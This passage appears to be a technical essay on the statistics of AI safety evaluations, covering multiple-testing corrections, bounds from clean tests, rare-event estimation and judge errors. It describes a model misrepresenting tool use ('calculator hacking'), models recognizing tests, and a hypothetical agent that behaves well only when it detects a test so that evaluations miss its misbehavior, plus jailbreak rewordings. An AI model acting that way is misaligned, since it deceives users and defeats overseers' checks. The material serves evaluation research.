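$$c = 1-(1-\alpha)^{1/m} = 1-0.95^{1/40} \approx 0.00128$$

This is slightly less strict than Bonferroni, but it can be too lenient when the tests are negatively dependent. For example, if no two false alarms could occur together, their chances would add up to 5.13%. The gain over Bonferroni is so small that it rarely justifies assuming independence.

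Either correction causes a much larger loss of power. Suppose the evaluator runs 300 attempts for each behavior. A test at the 5% level raises an alarm if the judge finds seven or more cases, while a test at Bonferroni's level raises one only at ten or more. If the true rate is 3%, three times the limit, the correction lowers the chance of an alarm from 80% to 41%.

Holm's method recovers some of this power without any further assumption. The evaluator sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/40, the next with 0.05/39, the next with 0.05/38 and so on. The evaluator stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold and rejects every null hypothesis before it. When the method first reaches a true null hypothesis, it can have rejected at most the *m* − *m*₀ false ones, so the threshold at that point is at most *α*/*m*₀. A false alarm therefore requires at least one of the *m*₀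 true null hypotheses to have a p-value of *α*/*m*₀ or less, which has probability at most *m*₀ × *α*/*m*₀ = *α*.

Holm's method rejects every null hypothesis that Bonferroni's does, but often no others. In Hemerik's example with 279 predictors of house prices, Bonferroni rejected 36 null hypotheses. Holm then raised the threshold from 0.000179 to 0.000206 and rejected no more. In the evaluation of 40 behaviors, nine cases in 300 attempts give a p-value of 0.0036, and Holm would raise an alarm only after rejecting at least 27 of the other null hypotheses. Bonferroni also limits the expected number of false alarms to 0.05, which Holm does not always do. This matters if the developer has to investigate each false alarm separately.

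### Using the dependence between tests

Errors in tests of an agent's behavior often occur together. One judge may label all 40 behaviors in the same set of attempts, and a single confusing task can cause several false alarms. In the extreme case where all 40 p-values are always equal, Bonferroni's correction limits the chance of any false alarm to 0.125%, even though the evaluator would have accepted 5%.

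Resampling methods estimate the dependence from the data. Suppose an evaluator runs an old and a new version of an agent on the same 200 tasks and compares how often each version shows each of the 40 behaviors. If the versions behave identically, the labels "old" and "new" are interchangeable. The evaluator can therefore flip a coin for each task, swap the two versions' results on that task if it lands heads, and recalculate all 40 differences in units of their standard errors. The evaluator repeats this several thousand times, records the largest difference in each round, and sets the threshold at the value that only 5% of rounds exceed.

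This procedure is called the maxT method. Swapping all 40 labels for a task together preserves the dependence between them, so the threshold is lower when the behaviors tend to occur together. If they always occurred together, the threshold would be the same as for a single test. Stepwise versions remove the rejected null hypotheses and repeat the procedure with the rest, as Holm's method does.

The coin flips are valid only if swapping would make no difference under the null hypothesis. An evaluator who compares one agent with a fixed limit of 1% has no second version to swap with. The evaluator can instead use the bootstrap, which draws tasks from the sample at random with replacement and recalculates the rates each time. This works poorly for rare behaviors. If a behavior never occurred in the original sample, it cannot occur in any redraw, so its rate would appear to have no uncertainty.

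### Simulations of small AI evaluations

In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) compared these corrections on simulated data to choose the default settings for evalstats, a software package for analyzing AI evaluations. Each simulated evaluation scored between 3 and 20 systems on the same items and tested every pair, so 20 systems required 190 tests. In some simulations all the systems were equally good, and any significant difference was a false alarm. In others one system was best, and Arawjo counted how often each method distinguished it from all the others. A second set of simulations drew samples of 10 to 100 items from real benchmark results for three or five models.

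The comparison included Shaffer's procedure, which improves on Holm's by using logic. If systems A and B differ, then C cannot be equal to both of them. With three systems, at most one of the two remaining null hypotheses can be true after the first rejection, so the procedure tests both at the full 5% instead of 2.5%. The results for items scored as pass or fail were:

| Correction | Any false alarm, synthetic data | Best system identified, synthetic data | Any false alarm, real data | Best system identified, real data |
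|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 2.3% | 21.0% | 2.0% | 12.0% |
| Holm | 2.3% | 21.9% | 2.0% | 13.4% |
| Shaffer | 2.3% | 22.8% | 2.0% | 15.1% |
| Romano–Wolf (stepwise bootstrap) | 3.5% | 22.8% | 4.2% | 14.3% |
| Westfall–Young (permutation) | 4.6% | 22.9% | 3.8% | 14.4% |

The resampling methods had error rates closer to the 5% limit, but they gained almost no power over Shaffer's procedure and did slightly worse on the real data. For scores on a continuous scale, power ranged only from 39.3% with Bonferroni to 41.6% with Westfall–Young. These figures are averages over many sample sizes and concern comparisons between systems, but they suggest that an evaluator who cannot detect a real difference should usually collect more data before looking for a better correction.

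Arawjo recommends Romano–Wolf for evaluations with at least 30 items and Shaffer's procedure for smaller ones. If any system has fewer than five observations of the rarer outcome, however, Arawjo recommends Shaffer's procedure at any sample size, because Romano–Wolf can then give too many false alarms. Many comparisons of misbehavior rates fall under this exception, since a behavior with a 1% rate should appear only about three times in 300 attempts. Shaffer's shortcut relies on the logical connections between pairwise comparisons of systems, so it gives the same result as Holm's method when an evaluator tests 40 logically unrelated behaviors.

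All of these corrections assume that the individual p-values are valid, but errors by the judge can make them invalid. Arawjo's tests on real judges' scores included a deliberately hard case in which a different judge scored each of two groups with no true difference. An ordinary t-test gave a false positive 57% of the time. Using a random sample of human labels to estimate and remove the judges' bias reduced this to 5.9%. Dividing the significance level by 40 does not remove such a bias, and with enough attempts even a small bias produces very small p-values.

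### When the null hypothesis is that the model is unsafe

The tests so far guard against flagging a harmless model. In safety work, the worse error is often to call an unsafe model safe, and failing to reject "this behavior occurs in at most 1% of attempts" is weak evidence of safety. An evaluator can reverse the null hypothesis to "this behavior occurs in more than 1% of attempts" and declare the model safe only after rejecting that hypothesis for all 40 behaviors. Patra and Jha recommend the same reversal to show that any effect is negligible, and stress that researchers should decide in advance how small an effect must be to count as negligible.

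Each of the 40 tests can then run at the full 5% level with no correction. If the model is unsafe, at least one behavior *j* is above its limit, so its null hypothesis *H*ⱼ is true. Declaring the model safe requires rejecting *H*ⱼ along with all the others, and therefore

$$P(\text{declare an unsafe model safe}) \le P(\text{reject } H_j) \le 0.05$$

The argument works for any number of behaviors and any dependence between them. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test, and *Familial inference* (2022) credits it to Berger in 1982. Companies can use the same rule when they want to show that a product change makes no important measure worse. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) likewise concludes that such all-or-none tests don't require adjusting the significance level.

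The drawback is low power. To reject a rate above 1% at the 5% level, an evaluator who finds no misbehavior needs 299 attempts per behavior, because 0.99^299 is just under 0.05. A quite safe model, with a true rate of 0.1% for every behavior, has a 74% chance of producing 299 clean attempts for any one behavior, but if the tests are independent, its chance of doing so for all 40 is less than one in 100,000.

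More attempts solve this by allowing a few failures. With 913 attempts per behavior, the evaluator can allow up to four cases and still reject a rate above 1%. The safe model fails each test 0.25% of the time, so its chance of failing at least one of 40 tests is at most 10%, even if the tests depend on one another. It therefore passes the whole evaluation at least 90% of the time. This is Bonferroni's reasoning again, used here to limit the chance of failing a safe model. The evaluation needs 913 attempts in total if the judge can check each attempt for all 40 behaviors, or 36,520 if every behavior needs its own tasks.

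The rule's chance of passing an unsafe model is also below 5% in most cases. *Power Under Multiplicity Project (PUMP)* (2021) gives the example of two independent tests with true null hypotheses, where the chance of rejecting both is *α*², or 0.25% when *α* is 5%. The chance of passing an unsafe model approaches 5% only when one behavior is barely above its limit and the others are far below theirs. *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) mentions raising the significance level of each test to make up for the low power. This would be a bad choice for a safety evaluation, because at a level of 20%, a model with a single serious fault could pass up to a fifth of the time.

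### When a correction is needed again

*Inconsistent multiple testing corrections* (2024) argues that researchers need a correction when any one of several rejections would be enough for a claim, but not when they make a separate claim about each null hypothesis, even if they test millions. This is right about the error rate of each claim. But if all the null hypotheses are true, a developer who runs 40 separate tests and investigates every alarm has an 87% chance of investigating at least one false alarm. The developer may reasonably want to limit that chance, or to use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to limit the share of alarms that are false.

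With the reversed null hypothesis, a correction is again needed if the evaluator clears behaviors individually. Suppose a report lists the behaviors on which the model passed, and a company uses the list to decide which permissions to give an agent. If 20 behaviors are just above the limit and the tests are independent, there is a 64% chance that the list wrongly includes at least one of them. Bonferroni's correction would limit this chance to 5%, but a behavior with no observed cases would then need 666 attempts instead of 299.

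A correction is also needed if a developer submits several versions of a model and releases whichever passes. Suppose ten versions each have one behavior just over the limit and would easily pass on the other 39. Each version has up to a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is as high as 40%. Rerunning a failed test once with fresh attempts raises the 5% to almost 10%. Checking the results repeatedly and stopping when they look favorable also invalidates the 5% guarantee.

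A release decision can combine both kinds of claim. If a developer wants to show that a new version is better on at least one of ten tasks and does not exceed the limit on any of 40 behaviors, the ten tests for improvement need a correction, but the 40 safety tests do not.

### Forecasting misbehavior from past conversations

These procedures can control errors due to chance only if the test attempts resemble real use. To make their tests realistic, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took de-identified ChatGPT conversations with an earlier OpenAI model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. They used an automated audit to look for new kinds of misbehavior in these replies, and a judge model to measure the rates of 20 known kinds, such as lying about a tool's results or giving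 unsafe advice about self-harm. After the release, they ran the same judge on real traffic to check the forecasts. They analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4.

One reason to use real conversations is that models can often recognize a test. A detector classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from ordinary evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for regenerated conversations was close to the rate for real ones.

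For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered three hypotheses in advance. The first was that the simulation would predict misbehavior rates better than assuming nothing had changed since the previous model. The second was that it would predict them better than OpenAI's existing evaluations, which use prompts that had caused trouble before. The third was that no new kind of misbehavior would occur in more than about 0.003% of replies. They updated the forecasts after the release, but before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

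The first hypothesis failed, as the simulation was closer in 11 of 20 categories but no better on average (p = 0.66). The second comparison, which covered nine categories, had a p-value of 0.006 until the researchers found an error in how they had calculated the rival forecasts. Fixing the error raised the p-value to 0.047, and they do not treat this result as confirmatory because they had already seen the outcomes. The result would also not be significant after a correction for the two comparisons, which would lower the threshold to 0.025. That correction is appropriate if the claim is that the simulation beats at least one of its rivals.

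The simulation seemed better than the existing evaluations at predicting whether a rate would go up or down. Over three releases, the real rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), and the existing evaluations in seven (54%). Three of the existing evaluations' six misses were for extremist content, where every model had scored zero, so the evaluations predicted no change. Over all 27 cases, including small changes, the simulation was right in 20 and the existing evaluations in 16. The advantage is plausible, but it rests on few cases, and the same nine categories recur in each release.

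The largest error involved calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The previous model's rate of 11.0 would have been a closer prediction. When Williams and colleagues regenerated GPT-5.4's own conversations, the resulting rate was still far off, so they attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one.

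Multiple testing corrections do not protect against an error like this. Suppose the limit had been 10 cases per 100,000 and the evaluator had regenerated 200,000 replies. A model at the limit would be expected to produce about 20 cases, but the simulation would have shown about three. The p-value for the hypothesis that the rate was above the limit would have been around three in a million, small enough for the model to pass under any correction in this section, although its real rate was more than three times the limit.

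Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because their actions depend on files and services that change. To avoid letting an unreleased model act on live systems, the researchers had another model imitate the tools' responses, with access to the original transcript, a matching copy of the code and records of past tool calls. A third model then tried to tell simulated coding sessions from real ones. It mistook the simulated session for the real one in 49.5% of pairs, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the imitating model had none of these aids, the figure was 11.6%. OpenAI later used deployment simulation to replay its employees' coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra.

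### A bound on missed behaviors

The third hypothesis concerned misbehavior that nobody had yet defined, so there was no fixed list of tests. Williams and colleagues audited a sample of about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 and assumed that the audit would find any new type that appeared in the sample at least ten times. They allowed a 5% chance of error in total and assumed that there were at most ten new types, which left 0.5% for each. The threshold *θ* is then the lowest rate at which a type has at most a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times:

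$$P(\text{Binomial}(700{,}000,\ \theta) < 10) \le \frac{0.05}{10}$$

The threshold is about 0.00286%, or one reply in 35,000. A type this common would appear 20 times on average in the sample. The audit found no new types, so the researchers concluded that no unseen type was above the threshold.

That conclusion did not need the correction. If some new type is above the threshold, the researchers can wrongly conclude that there is none only if that particular type appears fewer than ten times. By the same intersection-union argument, they could have allowed the full 5% for each type, which would have given a threshold of about 0.0022% without assuming a maximum of ten types. The correction is necessary for the stronger claim that the audit has found *every* new type above the threshold. If it had found two, for example, each other type above the threshold would have been another chance for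 the list to be incomplete.

The assumption that the audit never misses a type that appears ten or more times matters more than the correction. If the audit found such a type only 90% of the time, the chance of missing one at the threshold would be about 10% instead of 0.5%, and a larger sample would not help unless it also made the type easier to find. There is little evidence for perfect recall. The researchers found that their audit would have detected calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, but that is one fairly common behavior that they already knew about.

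## From a small test to a large deployment

Williams and colleagues audited real conversations with GPT-5.4 and found no new kind of misbehavior, but they still had to calculate how common an unseen kind could be. An evaluator whose agent has passed every test attempt has the same problem on a larger scale, because the agent may make thousands of times as many attempts in deployment as in the test.

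### The rule of three

Suppose an agent makes *n* independent attempts and all are clean. If its per-attempt rate is *p*, this happens with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. At the 5% level, the evaluator can reject every rate for which this probability is below 5%. The highest rate left over solves (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. Since ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, that rate is

$$p_{\max} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

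If an agent misbehaves in none of *n* attempts, the 95% upper bound on its misbehavior rate is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) to surgeons who report operations without complications, provided they have more than 30 patients. For an agent with 300 attempts and no misbehavior, the bound is 1%. With ten attempts, the rule gives 30%, while the exact bound is 26%. If the agent misbehaves in one of the *n* attempts, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*.

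Like a p-value, the 95% describes the method, not the probability that this agent's rate is below 3/*n*. That probability also depends on how plausible high rates were before the test.

The attempts have to be independent draws from the tasks the agent will face. Suppose an agent always misbehaves on 1% of tasks and never on the others. A test of 300 different tasks has a 5% chance of finding no misbehavior, but a test with ten attempts at each of 30 tasks has a 74% chance. For this agent, the second test gives only as much information as 30 attempts, so if it finds no misbehavior, the upper bound on the misbehavior rate is about 10%.

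### Clean tests per deployed attempt

A developer who wants the any-of-N rate to be at most *δ* needs (1 − *p*)^*N* to be at least 1 − *δ*. Combining this with the condition for the clean test gives the number of clean tests for each deployed attempt:

$$\frac{n}{N} = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\delta)}$$

To show with 95% confidence that the chance of any misbehavior in deployment is at most 1%, a developer needs about 298 clean tests for every planned attempt. With a million independent attempts, the misbehavior rate per attempt can be at most about 1 in 100 million, and showing this takes about 298 million clean tests. The ratio doesn't depend on the size of the deployment, so even 100 planned attempts require about 29,800 clean tests. If the test is only as large as the deployment and every attempt is clean, the 95% upper bound on the chance of any misbehavior in deployment is 95%, which provides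 hardly any assurance.

One run in Miao and colleagues' experiment cost $1.68. At that price, 298 million attempts would cost about $500 million. The judge would also have to be extremely accurate. If it wrongly flagged one clean attempt in 100,000, it would raise about 3,000 false alarms, and people would have to review them all before calling the test clean. If it caught only half of the real misbehaviors, the upper bound would double to 6/*n*.

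### Predicting the next *N* attempts

A Bayesian analysis asks directly how likely the next *N* attempts are to be clean. It starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes how plausible each rate is before the test, and updates it with the results. If the prior is uniform, so that every rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible, then after *n* clean attempts

$$P(\text{next } N \text{ clean}) = \frac{\int_0^1 (1-p)^{n+N}\,dp}{\int_0^1 (1-p)^{n}\,dp} = \frac{n+1}{n+N+1}$$

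A thousand clean attempts therefore give about an even chance that the next thousand will be clean. A 99% chance takes about 99 clean tests per deployed attempt, a third of the earlier 298. The earlier number is larger because it was chosen so that even the highest rate the test can't reject would meet the target, while the prediction averages over all the rates that are still plausible, many of them far below 3/*n*.

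| Acceptable chance of any misbehavior | Tests per deployed attempt, 95% bound | Uniform prior | Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 10% | 28 | 9 | 4.3 |
| 1% | 298 | 99 | 49 |
| 0.1% | 2,994 | 999 | 499 |

The Jeffreys prior, in the last column, is another standard choice for analysts who want to assume as little as possible. It puts more weight on rates near 0 and 1, and a clean test rules out those near 1. The two priors are both meant to express ignorance, but the number of tests they require differs by a factor of two.

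Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, conclude that analysts should use their prior knowledge. In their example, 167 patients received a new contrast agent for medical imaging and none had a serious reaction. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%. But the old agent caused such reactions in 0.15% of patients, so an analyst might expect a similar rate from the new one and be 95% sure that it is below 0.75%. With that prior, the upper bound after the test is 0.11%.

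A developer could build a prior from the previous model's misbehavior rate in the same way, but models can change more between versions than contrast agents do. The rate of calculator hacking in ChatGPT roughly tripled from one model to the next, and a strong prior would have made the developer slower to believe the increase.

Winkler and colleagues also warn that a deliberately high estimate, meant to be cautious, can make a danger look smaller. One author's newborn daughter tested positive for a rare disorder in a screening program that had produced about 13,000 correct negatives and no earlier positives. Her chance of having the disorder was 1.8% if they used the rule of three's upper bound as the test's false positive rate, but 5.3% if they used their best estimate of that rate.

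### The same problem in aircraft software

Software engineers ran into this problem decades ago. Regulators wanted catastrophic failures of some aircraft systems to occur less than once in a billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) used the any-of-N formula, treating each input to a program as an attempt. If the program's chance of failing in a ten-hour flight is one in a billion, the average time to the first failure is about 10 billion hours. Testing one copy for that long would take more than a million years, and testing 10,000 copies in parallel would still take 114 years.

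They also examined two shortcuts. One is to plot how the failure rate falls as programmers remove bugs and extend the line. For one program, the line implied that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing.

The other is to have three teams write the program separately and let the versions vote. If each version fails independently once in 10,000 hours, two will fail together about three times in 100 million hours. But if the teams make similar mistakes and two versions actually fail together once in 100,000 hours, the engineers' estimate would be over 300 times too low, and a year of testing would still have a 92% chance of showing no joint failure. When Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, joint failures were much more common than they would have been if the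 versions had failed independently. A developer who multiplies an agent's misbehavior rate by the rate at which a monitor misses misbehavior also assumes independence, but a confusing task may well cause both the agent to misbehave and the monitor to miss it.

Agents are easier to test than aircraft in one respect, because a developer can run many copies faster than real time. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited the debate after 20 years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and noted that cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubts then became whether the simulated environment was realistic and whether the program that checked the answers was right.

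### Prior knowledge and structure in place of tests

One reply to these calculations is that knowledge of how a system works can replace most of the testing, since engineers trust a bridge partly because they understand its design. Littlewood and Strigini addressed this reply in their original paper, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), where they considered a good record with similar products, simple designs, small changes to trusted designs, and mathematical proofs. Each helps, but less than one might hope. If a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten, a uniform prior still gives an 8% chance that the next product will fall short. A proof applies to a formal description of a program, which may leave out something about the real world.

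Strong conclusions therefore need strong prior beliefs. In one of their examples, an observer watches a system run for 1,000 hours without failure and concludes that it has a 50% chance of running for another million. To reach that conclusion, the observer must have believed before the test that the system had a 46% chance of running for a million hours, so the test added four percentage points.

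The prior matters much more if the system might have no faults at all. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) considers an assessor who is 70% confident that a simple safety system for a nuclear reactor is fault-free. If the other 30% is spread evenly over all failure rates, the chance that the next million uses will all be clean is 99.96% after 1,000 clean tests, compared with 0.1% under a uniform prior alone. But if the 30% is all on a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, that chance is 70% after the same tests, because a system with such a low rate would almost certainly have passed them too.

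Such a belief is hard to justify for a language model, since sampling gives some probability to a vast number of outputs, but easier to justify for the software around it. An agent with no network connection can't send an email, whatever tokens it produces, so the developer only has to show that the connection is closed. The British nuclear industry followed a similar principle. According to Littlewood and Strigini, its guidelines never allowed a claimed failure probability below 1 in 10,000 per use for safety-critical software, so separate safety mechanisms had to provide the rest of the protection.

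Assessors who can't justify a full prior can state part of one. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) gives the example of being 80% confident that a failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) calculates the lowest probability of future failure-free operation across a collection of such analyses, so the assessor doesn't have to choose among them.

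Developers can also expand a deployment in stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a proposal by Bishop and others in which a small early deployment limits the risk while safe operation builds confidence. Staging doesn't make misbehavior less likely. Under a uniform prior, an agent with 10,000 clean attempts has a 99% chance of misbehaving at least once before it reaches a million attempts, however many stages the developer uses. But staging lets the developer stop after the first incident, which helps if harm accumulates over many incidents but not if the first incident does most of the harm.

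### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

A clean test attempt gives so little information partly because it yields only a yes or a no. A query that produced a safe answer may still have had a sizable chance of producing an unsafe one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer to that query shows the behavior. They then forecast the highest elicitation probability among many more queries.

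They first convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, *ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises with *p*. Let *S*(*ψ*) be the share of queries that score above *ψ*. Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, implies that for many distributions (those with a "Gumbel" tail) ln *S* is close to a straight line among the highest scores. Jones and colleagues fit that line to the ten highest test scores by least squares. Setting *S* to 1/*n* then gives the score *Q*(*n*) that one query in *n* should exceed:

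$$\ln S(\psi) = a\psi + b \quad\Rightarrow\quad Q(n) = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}$$

The last step converts the score back into a probability, e^(−e^(−*Q*)). Along this line, each tenfold increase in queries multiplies −ln *p* by the same factor. Suppose one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10^−4, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10^−3. The size of the exponent falls from 4 to 3, so the factor is 3/4. Two more tenfold increases bring it to 2.25 and then 1.69, so the riskiest of 100,000 queries should have an elicitation probability of about 10^−1.69, or 2%.

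Jones and colleagues tried this on automatically written queries about how to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. They used 100, 500 or 1,000 test queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. To save computation, they usually measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence. They compared their forecasts with those from a log-normal method, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores instead of fitting a line to the top ten. They also forecast the share of risky queries and the chance that at least one answer contains the sentence.

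| Forecast | Average error, Gumbel tail | Average error, log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a risk threshold | 0.8 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Chance of at least one occurrence, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The errors are in orders of magnitude, so 1.7 means a factor of about 50. Forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were too low 34% of the time with the Gumbel tail and 72% of the time with the log-normal method. The Gumbel forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If the average error of 1.7 covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

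The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base versions, all several generations old, so these error rates may not hold for current models. Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling whole answers and checking them for a keyword. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, but they had to draw at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries. An agent's attempt takes far more compute than an answer, and few kinds of misbehavior consist of a single sentence.

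### Sampling from a less safe version of the model

Extrapolation deals with rare queries. Importance sampling deals with answers that are rare even when the query is fixed. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, make an unsafe version of a model by adding a vector to its internal activations, draw answers from that version, and correct for the change. If *q* is the unsafe version's probability of an answer *x*, *p* is the original model's, and *h* is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, the estimate from *k* answers is

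$$\hat{P}(\text{harm}) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 times and its unsafe version does so half the time. In 500 ordinary samples, the evaluator has a 95% chance of seeing no harmful answers. In 500 samples from the unsafe version, about 250 are harmful. Their average weight is 1/5,000, so the estimate is 1 in 10,000.

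Angell and colleagues tested five small models on 313 harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them when it always chose the most likely token, but to 74% at least once in 10,000 samples. Importance sampling matched the rates from brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate rates near 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. The comparison left out requests for which brute-force sampling found no harmful answers, so it doesn't confirm the paper's much lower estimates, one of which is 5 in a trillion.

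If the unsafe version seldom produces some kind of harm that the original model does produce, the estimate will usually be too low. Long outputs are also a problem because the weight *p*/*q* is a product over all the tokens. If the two models differ by a steady 1% per token, the weight changes by a factor of about 21,000 over 1,000 tokens, and an agent's attempt can be much longer than that. Angell and colleagues tested only single answers, and their method requires access to the model's parameters.

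In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimate the probabilities of even rarer events by training the unsafe version, without needing any examples of those events. They tested the method on over 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, using GPT-2 Small and a small Gemma model. For events defined by the presence of particular tokens, with probabilities between 10^−9 and 10^−7, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even after accounting for training. On GPT-2, 95% of repeated estimates typically fell within a factor of about 16 of the true probability, using only 128 samples each. They chose events whose true probabilities they could establish independently, which is seldom possible for misbehavior.

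Evaluators can also estimate the probability of a rare event in stages. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) adapts a technique from physics called multilevel splitting. If an event requires six stages, and each has a one-in-ten chance once the previous one has happened, the event's probability is one in a million, but a modest sample is enough to estimate the probability of each stage. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model and keep shifting effort toward the unfinished answers that look most likely to end in the event. An evaluator testing an agent could save an attempt when it looks risky and continue it many times from there.

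These methods rely on signals from inside the model. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) presents a method for evaluators without access to those signals. It is aimed at behaviors too rare for OpenAI's deployment simulation to measure precisely.

### When the tail, the users or the model differ from the test

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tested the Gumbel forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic, using the probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. The test and deployment prompts were randomly split from the same collection, so a change in users can't explain the low forecasts.

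The line gives a wrong forecast if the tail bends, or if deployment contains a risky kind of query that the test lacks. Suppose one query in 5,000 is of that kind. A test of 1,000 queries has an 82% chance of containing none, while a deployment of 90,000 will contain about 18. If the test contains none, a line through its ten highest scores can't reveal them. Schwarzer and Niekum also show that random error in those scores usually pushes the forecast upward. This may partly explain why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were seldom too low, but it doesn't protect against a missing kind of query.

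Schwarzer and Niekum train the model so that its highest risk scores do follow the line. In two artificial settings, this reduced the forecast's squared error by factors of 14 to 60 and also lowered the worst risks. But the training data has to contain the rare kinds of input, so a developer must already have some examples of them.

The forecast also needs at least ten test queries with an elicitation probability above zero, because the score is undefined at zero. If a developer estimates these probabilities by sampling and the agent has never misbehaved in any test, every estimate is zero and the developer cannot fit a line. The developer can still use the rule of three, but it takes many tests to show that misbehavior is rare.

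Jones and colleagues assume that users don't adapt to the model, but many people reword a request after a refusal. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each harmful request. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Qwen2.5-7B's chance of giving a harmful answer was 1 in 5,000 with the original wording and 45% with the worst rewording. Jones and colleagues' forecast treats every query as a random draw, so it doesn't account for someone who tries several wordings to find the one most likely to get a harmful answer.

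Angell and colleagues found that estimates from 30% of the rewordings predicted the worst risks among the other 70%. This is a mild test of how well the estimates carry over to new conditions, because with a random split, nearly every request in the second group would also have had rewordings in the first. The second group was also little more than twice as large as the first.

Failure-free tests in one setting support confidence in another only as far as the assumptions connecting the two settings allow. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives a numerical example for autonomous vehicles, starting with 200 failure-free scenarios in a new setting. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old setting raises the assessor's confidence from 84% to 90%. Confidence levels off there because its limit depends on the prior assumptions as well as the amount of old evidence.

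A model may also behave differently because it recognizes a test. Suppose an agent recognizes 99% of test attempts and behaves perfectly in them, but misbehaves in 1% of the attempts it takes to be real. Its misbehavior rate in tests is 1 in 10,000, so a test of 3,000 attempts has a 74% chance of finding no misbehavior. The rule of three would then put the rate below 0.1%, when the rate in deployment is 1%. If the agent recognized every test, running more attempts would not reveal the misbehavior. Importance sampling and the Gumbel forecast would also fail, because both rely on the model's behavior in tests.

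## How many reported misbehaviors are real

A judge can report misbehavior that never happened. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of clean attempts and its mistakes are independent. An evaluator runs a perfectly safe agent 100 times on each task and counts a task as failed if the judge flags any attempt. The chance of at least one false flag on a task is 1 − 0.99^100, so the agent will appear to misbehave on about 63% of tasks.

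This is a true multiple comparisons error, because each flag is a conclusion about an attempt and the score depends on the worst of 100 conclusions. Correcting for multiple comparisons therefore helps, as it does for ordinary tests. Keeping the chance of a false flag at 5% per task would require a judge that wrongly flags only about one clean attempt in 1,950. The evaluator could instead count a task only if the judge flags two attempts. This cuts the chance of wrongly counting a clean task from 63% to 26%, but it also misses misbehavior that occurs once in 100 attempts. The best remedy is usually for a person to read the flagged attempts. With 100 tasks, there would be about 100 false flags among 10,000 attempts, which is a manageable number.

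### One set of requests, three scores

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) show how much a score over many attempts depends on the judge. They sent 50 harmful requests to Meta's old open model Llama 2 7B, 100 times each, without any jailbreak. A request counted as a success for the attacker if the judge marked at least one of its 100 responses as a success.

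| Judge | One response per request | 100 responses per request |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword check | 0% | 100% |
| Trained classifier | 0% | 80% |
| Qwen3, following written criteria | 0% | 50% |

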